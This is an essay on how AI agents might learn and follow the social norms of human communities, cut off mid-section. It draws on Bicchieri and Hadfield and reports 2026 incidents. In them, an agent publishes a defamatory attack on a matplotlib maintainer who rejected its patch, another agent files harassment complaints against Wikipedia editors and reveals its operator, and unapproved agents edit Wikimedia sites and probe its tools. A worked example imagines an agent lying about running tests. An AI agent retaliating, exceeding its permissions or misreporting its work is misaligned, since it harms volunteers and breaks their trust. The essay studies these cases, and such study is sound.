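# Aligning AI agents with the social norms of human communities

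## What are social norms, and why would an AI agent need to follow them?

Social norms are the informal, mostly unwritten rules by which members of a group regulate one another's behaviour, such as returning favours, waiting one's turn to speak and keeping quiet in a library. Until recently only people had to follow such rules, but now AI agents do too. An AI agent is a system that plans and acts with little step-by-step supervision, and today it is usually built on a language model. Such agents now post in forums, submit code, send email and negotiate with people who never chose to deal with them. Researchers in computer science, law, economics and philosophy are asking whether developers can build agents that take part in human groups roughly as members do, by learning what a group expects, acting on it and responding when the group disapproves.

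Suppose someone finds that a free program maintained by volunteers crashes on a certain kind of file, and tells an AI agent to get the bug fixed. The agent may need only minutes to write a correction (a "patch"), but a volunteer has to read and accept it before it goes into the program, and maintain it afterwards. In a typical project, the volunteers expect a contributor to check whether someone has already reported the bug, and to leave it alone if someone else is working on it. They want a small change that fixes one thing, in the style of the surrounding code, with a note on how the contributor tested it. They also expect the contributor to answer questions, wait a week or two without sending daily reminders, avoid writing to the maintainer's private email address, and accept a refusal. Some projects want to know if a machine wrote the code, and others would rather not receive such code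 at all. The instruction "get the bug fixed" contains none of these expectations, and the project's written guide, if there is one, covers only some of them.

The user who gave the instruction is the agent's principal, meaning the person or organisation an agent acts for, including whoever set it running. An agent always has a principal. Darius, Hoppe and Aleksandrov observed in *Systemic Risks of Interacting AI* (2025) that no existing software agent sets its own goals without some overall goal that its developers fixed beforehand. The volunteers are not principals, but they can ignore the agent's messages, criticise the patch, close it unread or block the account. Each of these is a sanction, which is any penalty that a group imposes for a breach of its rules. Alignment usually means getting an AI system to do what people want and value. The bug shows why it matters which people, because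 the agent could satisfy its principal completely and still be a nuisance to everybody else.

### What makes a rule a social norm

A social norm, put a little more exactly, is a shared rule of behaviour that members follow because they expect others to follow it and to disapprove of breaches. The philosopher Cristina Bicchieri gave this idea a precise form in *The Rules We Live By*, the opening chapter of *The Grammar of Society* (2006). Bicchieri considers a rule R, a type of situation S and a population P. R is a social norm in P if a large enough part of P meets two conditions:

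- **Contingency.** Each of these people knows that R exists and applies to situations of type S.
- **Conditional preference.** Each prefers to follow R in such situations, provided that they hold an *empirical expectation* (enough others follow R) and a *normative expectation* (enough others think that one ought to follow R).

For some people the normative expectation is enough, because they accept that others have a right to expect the behaviour. Other people also need to believe that they might be sanctioned for breaking the norm or rewarded for following it.

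Suppose a project has a rule that anyone who submits patches also reviews other people's. Reviewing is dull, but a contributor does it because the others do it and would think badly of someone who didn't. The rule is a social norm because she would stop if she discovered that nobody else was reviewing, or that nobody minded if people skipped it.

Because the definition depends on what people would do if they held certain beliefs, a norm can exist even when nobody visibly obeys it. Bicchieri's example comes from Colin Turnbull's study of the Ik, a starving group of hunter-gatherers. The Ik repaired leaking roofs at night so that no neighbour could offer help and earn a favour in return. An observer who only counted acts of reciprocity would have found almost none, and would have missed the norm of reciprocity that explained why the Ik worked at night.

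Bicchieri (2014), in *Norms, Conventions, and the Power of Expectations*, uses game theory to show why the empirical expectation alone is too weak to sustain cooperation. Suppose two contributors each choose whether to review the other's patches. Without a norm, this is a prisoner's dilemma. Each does better by refusing, whatever the other does, so both refuse and end up worse off than if both had reviewed. A norm of cooperation changes how each ranks the outcomes.

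| I review? | The other reviews? | My ranking without the norm | My ranking with the norm |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yes | Yes | Second | Best |
| Yes | No | Worst | Worst |
| No | Yes | Best | Third |
| No | No | Third | Second |

Freeloading now attracts sanctions, so it drops from best to third. The new game has two stable outcomes, one in which both players review and one in which neither does. The players' expectations of each other determine which one they reach.

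The same concepts distinguish social norms from habits, conventions, moral rules and laws. People follow a habit, such as brushing their teeth, whether or not they think others do. A convention requires only the empirical expectation. Someone who bows where everyone else shakes hands looks odd, but he bears most of the loss himself, so others have little reason to punish him. Social norms arise where the individual would gain by doing something else. Moral rules apply regardless of what others do, so a soldier can't excuse an atrocity by saying that other soldiers did the same, though "nobody else pays" is a passable excuse for not paying one's dues. Laws are explicit rules that the state sets and backs with formal penalties. In the software project, the date format in the change log is a convention, reviewing is a social norm, the ban on hiding malicious code in a patch is a moral rule (and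 usually a law too), and the copyright licence is a matter of law.

These borders are not sharp, and Bicchieri concedes that the one between social and moral norms is open to debate. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Social Norms* (2011) summarises a rival definition from Brennan, Eriksson, Goodin and Southwood, in which a norm exists when a significant share of the group personally holds the matching attitude and a significant share knows this. Bicchieri does not require that anyone personally approve. In what psychologists call pluralistic ignorance, most members privately dislike a rule, but each believes that the others support it, and all of them comply. Someone building an agent can therefore get opposite answers from asking members in private what they think of a rule and from watching what they demand of one another. Bicchieri predicts that people will act on those demands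 rather than on their private opinions.

### Why nobody can write the list

Many social norms have never been put into words, so a developer has no complete list to give an agent. Prohibitions are also hard to learn by observation, since people who obey a rule against staring at strangers, for example, just don't stare. Bicchieri notes that newcomers to a country learn such rules by trial and error. *A theory of appropriateness with applications to generative artificial intelligence* (Leibo, Vezhnevets and colleagues, 2024) calls a norm implicit when the members of a community cannot state it in a standard form but agree on particular cases. Its example is how close to stand to someone in conversation.

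Norms also differ between groups. Cursing can suit an AI assistant that helps write comedy, but not one that helps a kindergarten teacher. Even within one group, a norm applies only in some situations. People are expected to repay a gift, for example, but not a bribe. In the talk *Alignment is social*, the economist and legal scholar Gillian Hadfield describes what happens when developers fix a rule in advance and ignore these differences. The makers of an image generator had taught it that drawing only white men is bad, and it applied this rule even when asked for pictures of German soldiers in 1943. A human illustrator would have known better, or would have asked what the pictures were for.

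Norms also change, so a list of them starts to go out of date as soon as it is finished. For example, smoking in company without asking was once normal, and it became unacceptable without a legislature having to announce the change in manners.

The last difficulty is that much of the content of social norms is arbitrary. In *Legible Normativity for AI Alignment*, Hadfield-Menell, Andrus and Hadfield (2018) call rules with no discernible direct effect on anyone's welfare "silly rules". *Reading the Room* (2026) gives dress codes, greeting rituals and etiquette as examples, and *Silly rules improve the capacity of agents to learn stable enforcement* (2020) describes such rules as ubiquitous. Bicchieri imagines a motorcycle club whose members all wear a red bandanna and take offence at anyone without one. An outsider could guess that the club has some rule against stealing from one another,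 because nearly every group needs one, but could not guess the bandanna rule. Members may still take such rules seriously. Leibo and colleagues, drawing on the political philosopher Michael Walzer, argue that people feel breaches of the accidental parts of their morality as strongly as breaches of the parts that other cultures share. An agent that worked out the rules by asking what does harm would therefore miss many that the group enforces.

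### The incomplete contract

Even a developer with no interest in manners has to deal with norms, because every instruction leaves things out. Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield (2018) made this argument in *Incomplete Contracting and AI Alignment* by comparing an AI system to a hired worker. In economic theory, the ideal agreement between a principal and a worker is a *complete contingent contract*, which fixes the worker's reward for every action in every possible state of the world. In practice, such contracts are routinely impossible. People cannot foresee everything, thinking through remote cases takes more effort than it is worth, and courts cannot verify some facts. Sometimes the parties leave a gap on purpose, planning to renegotiate or let a judge decide once they know more. Even a promise to deliver 100 pounds of peas next Tuesday for $200 is incomplete if it does not cover what happens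 when a hurricane destroys the crop.

Reinforcement learning trains a system by scoring its behaviour. The scoring rule, or *reward function*, serves as the contract, and it has gaps for similar reasons. When OpenAI rewarded a system for points in a boat-racing video game, the system learned to circle the targets that gave points and never finished the race. Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield regard such failures as routine and largely unavoidable. In their view, better engineering can reduce them but not end them. Instructions in plain English have similar gaps.

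People often hire one another under incomplete contracts, and this mostly works. To explain why, Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield use an example that Dario Amodei and colleagues published in 2016. A robot learns to carry boxes across an empty room. When a vase later stands in its path, the robot knocks it over because its reward doesn't cover vases. A person paid per box, under a contract that doesn't mention vases, would walk around it. Law and custom add an implied term to her contract, under which she may have to pay for a broken vase, lose her job, get a bad reputation, hear complaints or feel ashamed. Her employer knows this too, and can hire her without first listing every fragile object in the building.

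Adding vases to the robot's reward would not solve the problem, and neither would a general penalty for disturbing things. Perhaps the boxes hold equipment that trauma patients need at once, and nobody cares about the vase. Perhaps the vase is sacred, and the patients themselves believe that breaking it will anger the gods and hinder their recovery. What the worker ought to do depends on the community around her. Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield therefore think that loading a community's norms into a machine is as hopeless as writing the complete contract. They propose instead that the machine learn to predict what the surrounding community would judge wrongful, and count that judgement as a cost. (Hadfield had earlier modelled such communities with the political scientist Barry Weingast, as groups whose ordinary members do the punishing.)

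Without that ability, an agent that has only its instruction fills the gaps with whatever fixes the bug soonest. It might send a reminder every morning, or submit five versions of the patch and leave the volunteers to choose. Neither violates the instruction. Training can make this worse because, as Bengt Holmström and Paul Milgrom argued in 1991, strong incentives on a measurable task draw effort away from tasks that can't be measured, as when teachers paid by test scores teach to the test. Similarly, a developer who scores an agent on accepted patches doesn't measure how much of the volunteers' time it takes up.

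The vase example is now dated. Leibo and colleagues point out that early alignment researchers were thinking of planning systems with hand-written rewards, whereas today's systems have absorbed vast amounts of human writing. In 2016 it seemed hard to get a cleaning robot to throw away stray sweet wrappers but put aside stray phones. A language model already contains the information that phones usually belong to someone, and a user can simply tell it to behave as a human janitor would. This objection succeeds against the simplest version of the argument but is much weaker against the version about communities. An agent can infer from general knowledge of human life that volunteers dislike pestering, but not whether this project counts a reminder after five days as pestering, or whether its maintainers decided last month to refuse machine-written patches. Leibo and colleagues would probably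 agree, since they hold that each community sets its own standard. An agent may also recognize a norm correctly and still give it no weight against finishing the task.

Some developers now rely less on fixed rules. *AI Value Alignment for Evolving Social Norms* (2026) discusses Anthropic's latest constitution, a document of principles for its Claude models. The constitution contrasts predictable rules with judgement that can adapt to new situations. A constitution that favours judgement should in principle cope better with change. But an agent needs information to judge well, and in the case of the patch it needs to know what these particular volunteers accept.

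### One user's wishes, average preferences and a community's norms

Much work on alignment defines an aligned agent as one that tries to do what its user intends. Under that definition, the volunteers matter only so far as the user cares about them.

A second approach is to show many raters pairs of answers, ask which is better, and train the model towards the answers they prefer. The raters are still not the volunteers, and an average over people with different standards may suit no group in particular. Leibo and colleagues warn of a "lowest common denominator" model that talks to everyone like a corporate customer-service representative. Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield object more fundamentally that a norm is a pattern that emerges from people's dealings with one another, not a sum of their individual preferences. What people prefer to do often depends on how they expect the community to react,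 so a survey of preferences may record the effects of norms without identifying the norms themselves. The clearest case is pluralistic ignorance, where a private poll would show that most members dislike a rule, but an agent that acted on the poll would face the sanctions that keep everyone else following it.

In an essay on AI and democracy for the Knight First Amendment Institute, Hadfield, Trivedi and Hadfield-Menell extend the criticism to written principles. They think collecting preferences and encoding laws are both worth doing, but that both treat values as fixed, when a society's norms consist of behaviour and beliefs that keep changing. Leibo and colleagues go further and reject the search for any objective that all of humanity would share if it understood enough. They hold that societies contain disagreements no argument will remove, and function anyway because norms, courts and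 legislatures limit the resulting conflicts.

An agent that follows norms can still work for its user. Oldenburg and Zhi-Xuan (2024), in *Learning and Sustaining Shared Normative Systems via Bayesian Rule Induction*, express the combination as a formula. In simplified notation, the agent chooses actions to maximise

R′ = R − Σ p(n) · C(n) · v(n)

where R is the reward for the task, p(n) is the agent's estimate of the probability that norm n is in force, C(n) is the cost it attaches to breaking n, and v(n) is 1 if it breaks n and 0 if it does not. The sum runs over all the norms that the agent considers possible. Learning a community's norms improves the estimates p(n). It does nothing for C(n), and an agent with C(n) set to zero could predict every norm in the project and ignore them all.

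Aligning an agent with norms also has a serious problem, because norms can be bad. Bicchieri's examples include honour killing, which families carry out under the threat of ridicule and ostracism. Leibo and colleagues note that slaveholding societies considered their conduct appropriate, and cite research showing that women are more likely than men to volunteer for thankless office work, to be asked to do it and to agree. An agent that had learned the norms of such a workplace would also ask women more often. A private poll has an advantage here because it can reveal resentment that public compliance hides.

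Communities also overlap. American constitutional law lets a religious group shun members who dress immodestly but forbids it to abuse children, so a higher authority limits the group's own norms. Many of the groups that an agent deals with have no such authority to settle conflicts between them. If a software project's volunteers, the company that hosts their code and the user's employer all expect different things of the same patch, the agent could predict all three reactions correctly and still not know which group to satisfy.

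## What has happened when AI agents entered human communities?

AI agents have broken the rules of software projects and Wikipedia, and volunteers have tightened those rules in response. Most of the well-documented cases date from 2026, after new free software made it easy to leave an agent running unattended. In two of them, volunteers turned an agent away, and it publicly accused them of mistreating it.

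### A rejected patch at matplotlib

In February 2026 an agent tried to contribute a patch to matplotlib, a free Python library for drawing charts, which people download about 130 million times a month. Scott Shambaugh, a volunteer maintainer, described the incident in four blog posts. In the first, *An AI Agent Published a Hit Piece on Me* (2026), he explains that coding agents had caused a surge of poor contributions, which strained the people who review code. The project had therefore started requiring a "human in the loop" for all new code, meaning a person who can show that they understand the changes.

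The agent, which worked under the name MJ Rathbun, submitted a patch meant to make the library slightly faster. The patch addressed a task that the project had labelled a "good first issue", meaning that it was meant for beginners. Shambaugh had spent longer describing the task and measuring the possible gain than he would have needed to make the change himself, because a beginner who completes an easy task may learn something and join the project. An agent that reads only the description finds an easy bug and fixes it, so no beginner can learn from it. Shambaugh closed the agent's pull request under the human-in-the-loop rule and considered this routine.

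The agent then published a post of about 1,100 words titled "Gatekeeping in Open Source: The Scott Shambaugh Story" and linked to it from the discussion of the rejected patch (Willison, 2026). The agent had searched Shambaugh's own contributions for signs of hypocrisy, and it presented some invented details as fact. It wrote that he felt threatened by AI, was protecting his "little fiefdom" and had rejected good code out of prejudice. In a second post, it listed fighting back among the lessons it had learned. It later published an apology, but the attack stayed online and the agent kept submitting code to other projects.

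The agent argued that a project should judge code on its merits, whoever wrote it. About a quarter of the comments Shambaugh saw took the agent's side, generally where someone had linked directly to its blog. But matplotlib's rule was about reviewers' time, and the "good first issue" label was about teaching, so good code was not enough reason to accept the patch. The maintainers later decided that the speed gain was too fragile to be worthwhile, and would not have accepted the patch from anyone.

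For several days nobody knew whom to hold responsible. The agent ran on OpenClaw, a free program that people install on their own computers, so no company could switch it off. Six days after the attack, the person who had set it up came forward anonymously. According to the operator's statement, which Shambaugh reproduces, the agent was a "social experiment" to see whether it could contribute to scientific software. The operator had told it to find and fix bugs in such projects, submit the patches and blog about its work. After that the operator mostly sent messages of five to ten words. When the agent reported that someone had commented on its code, the operator usually replied with something like "you respond, dont ask me". The operator denied ordering the attack or reading it before publication, and said their only reaction to the complaints about it was to tell the agent to "act more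 professional".

The operator also published the agent's "soul" file, the plain-English text that defines an OpenClaw agent's personality. It opened with "Your a scientific programming God!" and told the agent to have strong opinions and not to let "humans or AI bully or intimidate you". Its one firm rule was not to be an asshole or leak private information. That rule did not prevent the attack, perhaps because it gives little guidance to an agent that has already classified a maintainer's refusal as bullying. Shambaugh was struck by how tame the file was, with none of the elaborate tricks people use to get around a model's safety training.

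The news site Ars Technica published an article about the incident that included quotations from Shambaugh that an AI tool had made up. The site withdrew the article and admitted the error, the reporter apologised, and readers left more than 1,300 comments under the site's statement. Shambaugh considers this an example of reputation working as it should, because the readers knew whom to blame and the site needed their trust. Nobody could put similar pressure on MJ Rathbun, because its operator could have replaced it with a copy under another name. Shambaugh asked the operator to shut the agent down, and its account then became inactive.

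### An agent that cited Wikipedia's policies

A similar conflict broke out on Wikipedia the following month. The fullest report is *TomWikiAssist*, a post on The Wikipedian, a blog about the encyclopedia. In the first week of March 2026, an account called TomWikiAssist began editing pages on AI safety and forecasting, and created several new articles. The volunteers who check every new article recognised the prose as machine-written and flagged it on 6 March.

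The agent soon admitted that it was an AI running on Anthropic's Claude through OpenClaw. It put a notice on its user page and took responsibility for checking its sources. This openness met one of the community's expectations, but the agent had still violated the most important one, Wikipedia's existing ban on using language models to write new articles from scratch. One editor posted a string of characters that causes Claude to stop responding, which stopped the agent's replies, and another editor blocked the account.

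Blocked users can normally still write on their own talk page, where editors discuss an account's conduct. Some days later, the editor who had imposed the block asked there what the agent had been for. The agent answered at length and named its supposed operator, which may have broken a strict Wikipedia rule against revealing users' identities. Another editor promptly posted the stop string again, but it no longer worked. That editor searched the agent's public code and found evidence that the operator had since changed it.

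The agent then drafted a formal complaint against this editor. It cited the civility policy because the editor had called it a "clanker", the harassment policy because of the stop string, and the personal attacks policy because people had asked who its operator was. The block kept it from posting on the noticeboard for such complaints, so it asked any uninvolved editor to file the complaint for it. Instead, it lost the right to edit its talk page. On its blog, it called the block fair but portrayed the editors as hostile, and it didn't mention the complaint. 404 Media's *An AI Agent Was Banned From Creating Wikipedia Articles* quotes the agent's protest at being questioned about "whether I was real enough to have made those choices".

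The agent found relevant policies and the right noticeboard, and it wrote in the style that editors use with one another, but it was much worse at predicting how they would react. Wikipedia had not decided whether its protections for contributors cover a machine, and a complaint from a blocked account was unlikely to settle the question. The operator's role is also unclear. He called the ban an "overreaction", and according to Gizmodo he admitted that he "might have suggested" that the agent write about its experience.

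### Bots without approval

Wikipedia allows automated editing if a bot's owner discloses the bot and gets the community's approval before it starts. Bots have edited the site since 2002, and by 2013 one of them had created a million short articles across several languages.

On 5 October 2026 the Wikimedia Foundation, the nonprofit that runs Wikipedia, announced that it had found AI agents on its sites and that nobody had sought approval for them. It believes OpenAI operated them. Bot Mutiny's *Wikimedia Says OpenAI Agents Edited Its Wikis* (2026) quotes the announcement at length. Almost all the edits were tests in "sandbox" areas that general readers don't see, but a few changed the settings of a citation tool, which the foundation suspects was an attempt to misuse it. Agents also tried and failed to compromise a public note-taking tool. Their millions of automated requests may have contributed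 to a partial outage of a data service in May. The foundation found no evidence that the agents had compromised its systems or data.

The community had little opportunity to show its disapproval at the time. Muncaster (2026) reports in *Wikimedia Says Rogue AI Agents Abused its Platforms* that the Wikimedia Foundation investigated only after reading about similar behaviour elsewhere. Its chief product and technology officer, Selena Deckelmann, stressed how hard it was to trace the activity to anyone. Disapproval in October came too late to affect what an agent did in May, and can only influence the company that builds the next one.

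In this case, the Wikimedia Foundation could name the company involved, OpenAI. *Wikimedia Foundation* (Greig, 2026) reports that OpenAI did not respond to questions from the news site The Record, and that senators from both parties had recently suggested making AI companies liable for damage their agents cause. Earlier in the year, a swarm of OpenAI's agents had hijacked a German wiki. The company confirmed this only after Reuters revealed it, according to Fortune (2026). Meanwhile, the people who run the sites bear the costs. The foundation reported in 2025 that bots had driven a 50% rise in its bandwidth use since 2024.

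### What the AI Village adds

The AI Village, a project of the research initiative AI Digest, lets people watch agents for much longer than the few days of trouble that news reports usually cover. Christine Kozobarich followed it as an outside observer and describes it in *What To Expect When You're Expecting (A World of Multi-Agent Systems)* (2026). The Village began with four agents working two hours a day and grew to 27 working eight. Each has its own virtual computer, and they communicate through a group chat, email and shared documents. They spend one to three weeks on a goal, such as opening merchandise stores or reducing global poverty. Kozobarich compares the Village to a field site rather than a controlled experiment.

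Many of the problems there involved memory. At the start of a session, an agent receives its goal, recent messages and a memory file. After 40 actions it has to decide what to add to the file, and it condenses the file when it grows too long. Kozobarich found that agents tend to keep their conclusions in this process but lose the doubts and reasons behind them. An agent may later read that it resolved an issue and believe this, even though its original check was incomplete. The agents also wrote onboarding guides without directing newcomers to them, and wrote lists of lessons that they then had to relearn.

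A human contributor who has had an embarrassing argument with a maintainer will probably remember it. According to its soul file, MJ Rathbun woke up "fresh" each session, and its files were its memory. A community's correction of such an agent lasts only if the agent records it, keeps it when condensing its files and applies it the next time. If the agent keeps the verdict ("patch rejected") but not the reason ("this task was for beginners"), it may avoid one project and repeat the mistake at another.

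### The rules that communities have adopted

Matplotlib's rule makes a person answerable for each patch. The project can ask the contributor to explain the changes, so it doesn't have to determine how much of the code a machine wrote. The rule also limits the number of patches, because an agent can produce them much faster than its operator can understand them.

In March 2026, Wikipedia's editors adopted a guideline against using language models to generate text for new or existing articles. *Wikipedia editors adopt stronger rules against AI-generated content* (Adair, 2026) reports overwhelming support in a discussion among more than 40 editors. One reason Ilyas Lebleu gave for proposing the guideline was the growing problem of AI agents as well as people using these models. Editors may still ask a model to suggest improvements to their own writing if they review the result and the model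 adds no content of its own. Semafor's *Wikipedia bans use of AI to 'generate or rewrite' articles* (2026) reports that translation is also still allowed.

A ban on content is hard to enforce against an agent that writes well and doesn't announce itself. Some editors argued that Wikipedia's existing rule on "bot-like editing" already covered agents. According to The Wikipedian, others replied that the rule was designed for programs that edit quickly and in bulk, whereas an agent can work at a human pace. On 19 March editors reported a second suspected agent, HermeneuticMind, which had ignored warnings while editing a range of articles. It did not object when they blocked it.

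Other communities are still deciding. In May 2026, developers of Bitcoin Core, the main software for the Bitcoin network, considered a written policy on AI contributions. The review record in Bitcoin Core's *doc: add an AI contribution policy* (2026) lists several approvals and one objection to the whole idea. The Wikimedia Foundation wants AI companies to make it easy for website owners to identify agents and choose how to deal with them. Unless a community can identify agents, it can't apply a rule about them consistently, whether it wants to exclude them or welcome them on conditions.

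Few of these rules exclude AI from every role. Wikipedia cofounder Jimmy Wales says in AFP's *Wikipedia won't let AI edit articles, cofounder says* that AI is not trustworthy enough to edit directly, but that agents could usefully alert human editors to obscure news they would otherwise miss. Volunteers would still have to read the alerts, but they would not have to remove text added by the agent.

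### How much was the agent's doing?

The agents could have discovered the norms involved in each of these conflicts. Matplotlib had a policy, and Wikipedia publishes its rules on both bots and machine-written articles. The agents also used moral language, with MJ Rathbun writing about prejudice and TomWikiAssist about harassment. Both treated a community's refusal as a wrong done to them and contested it. It is difficult to say how much of that reaction came from the model and how much from the person who configured it.

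Shambaugh set out three explanations of the attack on him and gave odds for each:

| Explanation | Odds | Some of the evidence for it |
|---|---|---|
| The agent wrote and published the attack on its own | 75% | It was active for 59 hours without a break; it wrote long posts very quickly; the operator denies involvement |
| The operator ordered or approved the attack | 20% | The operator is anonymous and has released no private logs, and could have sent instructions at any time |
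| A person pretended to be an agent | 5% | Nobody had seen an attack like this before; people do pose as bots |

The 59 hours of activity are strong evidence against the last explanation, because a person would have had to sleep. They are much less help in distinguishing the first two, since an agent that works around the clock can still receive a one-line order. To distinguish those, Shambaugh has to rely mainly on the operator's word and on circumstantial evidence, such as the agent's later apology, which would be odd behaviour for a troll. Before the operator came forward, 404 Media had concluded that no one could tell from the available information whether the agent acted autonomously. A hoax was a realistic possibility. Shambaugh cites an early Tsinghua University estimate that humans posing as bots produced 54% of the activity on Moltbook, a social network for AI agents.

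Even under the first explanation, the operator bears much of the responsibility, because they let the agent publish without review and kept it running after the attack. It is less clear who wrote the combative lines in the soul file, because OpenClaw agents can edit their own soul files. The operator did not know when the instruction not to stand down had appeared. Shambaugh suspects that the operator wrote some lines and the agent added others.

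Shambaugh thinks it matters less than people assume whether the operator ordered the attack or the agent acted alone, since easy, untraceable harassment is harmful whoever starts it. A Wikipedia editor made a similar point about TomWikiAssist, saying the community would respond in the same way to an agent and to a human pretending to be one. That view is reasonable for people who have to protect a project, but the distinction matters more to someone designing an agent. If the operator ordered the attack, the agent should have refused. If the agent acted alone, it needed a better response to rejection, and perhaps a persona that didn't encourage it to fight.

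The cases are also a skewed sample. They became public because an agent blogged about its grievances or a large organisation investigated. Nobody has a reason to write about an agent that submits a decent patch and accepts a refusal. Agents that conceal themselves may also escape notice. In 2025, for example, University of Zurich researchers ran undisclosed AI accounts on r/changemyview, a debating forum on Reddit. Human newcomers break rules and resent rejection too, and a handful of incidents cannot show whether agents do so more often.

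## What must an agent be able to do to take part in a community's norms?

TomWikiAssist's failure on Wikipedia suggests that an agent needs more than knowledge of a community's rules to take part in its norms. To work out what else it needs, researchers start from theories of how people take part in norms, and these theories disagree. Some hold that people keep rules because they expect others to punish breaches, while others hold that people do what someone like them normally does, without weighing the consequences. An agent that weighed penalties would behave differently from one that followed precedent, especially when nobody was watching.

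### How a group gets its members to punish the same things

Hadfield and Weingast (2011), in *What is Law?*, asked how rules could hold among people who have no police and no special wish to be good. Even a selfish person will follow a rule if others reliably punish breaches. Getting people to punish is harder, because punishing burdens the punisher, the victim is often somebody else, and it achieves little unless other members punish the same behaviour.

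Their model has two buyers who trade repeatedly with one seller. Each buyer pays a price P in advance, and a proper delivery costs the seller c. Now and then the seller has a chance to deliver something faulty and save that cost. A buyer can respond only by boycotting the seller for one period. If δ is the value today of one unit of next period's profit, each boycotting buyer costs the seller δ(P − c). The model concerns cases where one boycott is too weak to deter cheating but two are enough:

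δ(P − c) < c < 2δ(P − c)

Suppose the price is 10, the cost is 6 and δ is 0.9. Cheating one buyer saves the seller 6. If only that buyer then boycotts him, he loses 3.6, so he cheats, but if both buyers boycott him, he loses 7.2, so he delivers. Similarly, a contributor to a software project can keep sending careless patches after one maintainer starts ignoring him, as long as another still accepts his work.

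The buyers therefore need to act together, but each has a private view of what counts as a bad delivery. A late shipment may ruin one buyer and make no difference to the other. They can coordinate if both consult the same source of verdicts, such as a court, a merchant guild or the village elders. This source is the group's classification institution, and it needs no power to punish. Hadfield and Weingast (2014), in *Microfoundations of the Rule of Law*, took the term from computer science, where a classifier sorts items into categories, as a spam filter does with email.

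In the model, when the seller wrongs buyer A, buyer B joins A's boycott to show that she still supports the shared classification. As long as both buyers show this support, the seller expects joint boycotts and stops committing the wrongs that the classification covers, including wrongs to B. If B doesn't join, A concludes that the classification no longer suits B and stops boycotting too.

Suppose that the goods are worth 14 to B, and that without deterrence one delivery in five is worthless to her. Her average gain is then 0.8 × 14 − 10 = 1.2 per period. If the threat of boycotts prevented every bad delivery, she would gain 4. By giving up 1.2 once, she can get as much as 2.8 more in every later period. With these numbers, B should join the boycott even if the classification covers only 5% of the deliveries that she would consider bad. Buyer A needs a closer match, because A starts the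 boycott, stays out for two periods and can't be sure that B will follow. If A thinks there is a 50% chance that she will, the classification has to cover about 20% of the deliveries that A considers bad.

People who disagree about many things can therefore enforce the same norms. Hadfield applies this to AI, arguing that human societies align people's behaviour with a shared classification and do not need to give everyone the same preferences. But if the classification ignores a buyer's concerns, that buyer will stop boycotting, and deterrence will collapse. Hadfield and Weingast use conditions like this to derive several features that legal philosophers associate with the rule of law, such as rules that are public, clear, stable and general.

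The argument for joining is much weaker in a large group. In the model, either buyer's absence ruins the boycott. In a project with 200 members where 20 objectors are enough, one member's silence changes nothing and hardly anyone notices it. She may have other reasons to object, such as a dislike of cheats, but Hadfield and Weingast deliberately leave these out of the model. The model also assumes that everyone sees every delivery, and it omits malicious complaints. Its rules protect only people whose participation in punishment matters. Hadfield and Weingast acknowledge that if two members of an elite can together deter the seller, the elite's rules can ignore a peasant who also buys from him.

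### Competence and compliance

Hadfield, Trivedi and Hadfield-Menell have since restated these ideas in a form that applies to AI agents. They describe a community's norms with three elements:

- The *classification*, C, labels each action in each situation as permissible or impermissible.
- The *sanctioning scheme*, σ, gives the probability of each response a member might make to an action, such as silence, criticism or a block.
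- The *equilibrium*, π\*, is a pattern of behaviour in which violations trigger sanctions and no member could do better by changing only their own behaviour.

A new agent doesn't know any of these. It assigns probabilities to the possibilities, revises them as it gets feedback, and chooses actions by their material payoff minus the sanctions it expects. This kind of problem is called a Bayes-adaptive Markov decision process. Suppose an agent thinks there is a 50% chance that a project treats a reminder after five days as pestering. If the project does, maintainers criticise such a reminder 40% of the time, and if it doesn't, 5% of the time. When the agent sees a maintainer criticise someone for such a reminder, its estimate should rise to 89%. When it sees one pass without comment, its estimate should fall only to 39%, because maintainers often say nothing even when they mind.

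The agent must also work out what a sanction was for. MJ Rathbun, for example, blamed prejudice for a rejection that was based on matplotlib's rule on human review. An agent that makes this mistake can be sanctioned repeatedly without learning which norm it broke.

An agent is normatively competent to within ε (a small number) if, across a range of possible communities, it does at most ε worse than an agent that knew each community's norms from the start. Memorising one project's rules is therefore not enough. Perfect competence may be impossible, because an agent that can discover a rule only by breaking it and taking the penalty will always do somewhat worse than one that already knew it.

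A separate measure, *sanction regret*, captures normative compliance. It is the number of sanctionable actions an agent takes beyond those that occur in the equilibrium, with later actions weighted less. Sanctionable actions count even if nobody notices them.

The difference appears when an agent can gain by breaking a rule. Suppose a project requires contributors to run all its tests before they submit a patch. An agent could skip the tests and claim it ran them. It gains 2 by skipping them and loses 10 if it is caught.

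| Chance of getting caught | Expected result of skipping the tests | Agent that is only competent | Compliant agent |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 2 − 0.1 × 10 = +1 | Skips them | Runs them |
| 50% | 2 − 0.5 × 10 = −3 | Runs them | Runs them |

The competent agent changes its behaviour at a 20% chance of being caught, where the expected sanction equals the gain. The two rows could describe an AI agent and a human contributor to the same project. In equilibrium, by definition, ordinary members don't gain by breaking a rule, so maintainers must catch humans who break it at least 20% of the time. But if an agent can produce a convincing test report in seconds, maintainers may catch it only 10% of the time, and a rule that restrains every human in the project would fail to restrain even a perfectly competent agent.

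The definitions can conflict. At 10%, the compliant agent earns 1 less than a fully informed agent would, so by a strict enough standard it isn't competent in that situation. A developer who trained an agent for competence alone would be training it to lie about the tests.

Hadfield, Trivedi and Hadfield-Menell compare compliance to Adam Smith's *impartial spectator*. In *The Theory of Moral Sentiments* (1759), Smith proposed that a moral person imagines what a fair and well-informed observer would think of their conduct. Such a person wants to avoid deserving blame, not just receiving it. A contributor who lies about the tests and gets away with it is still what Smith called "the natural and proper object of blame".

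Sanction regret is only a rough measure of what Smith had in mind. Because it counts breaches without weighing them, an agent that sends two early reminders scores worse than one that hides malicious code in a patch once. It also takes the community's classification as given. If colleagues expect women to do the thankless office work, an agent that always asks women to do it has no sanction regret, although a fair-minded observer might well object. Finally, sanction regret measures compliance but does not explain what would make an agent comply. Smith's moral person wants to be free of blame, and a developer would have to give an agent something that had the same effect.

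### Acting without calculating

People rarely think about penalties when they lower their voices in a library. *A Theory of Appropriateness That Accounts for Norms of Rationality* (Leibo, Vezhnevets and colleagues, 2026) treats this as the normal case. It proposes that people act by *predictive pattern completion*. The brain uses what a person sees and remembers to predict what comes next, much as a language model continues a text, and the prediction becomes the action.

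In their example, a hungry woman called Alice likes apples and sees an apple and a banana. The likely continuation is that she eats the apple. If she also remembers that her friend Bob asked her to save it for him, the likely continuation is that she eats the banana. A memory that eating apples is forbidden would have a stronger effect and would come to mind in many more situations. If she sees a plate instead of the banana, she needs no memory that plates are inedible, because her general knowledge already makes eating one very unlikely.

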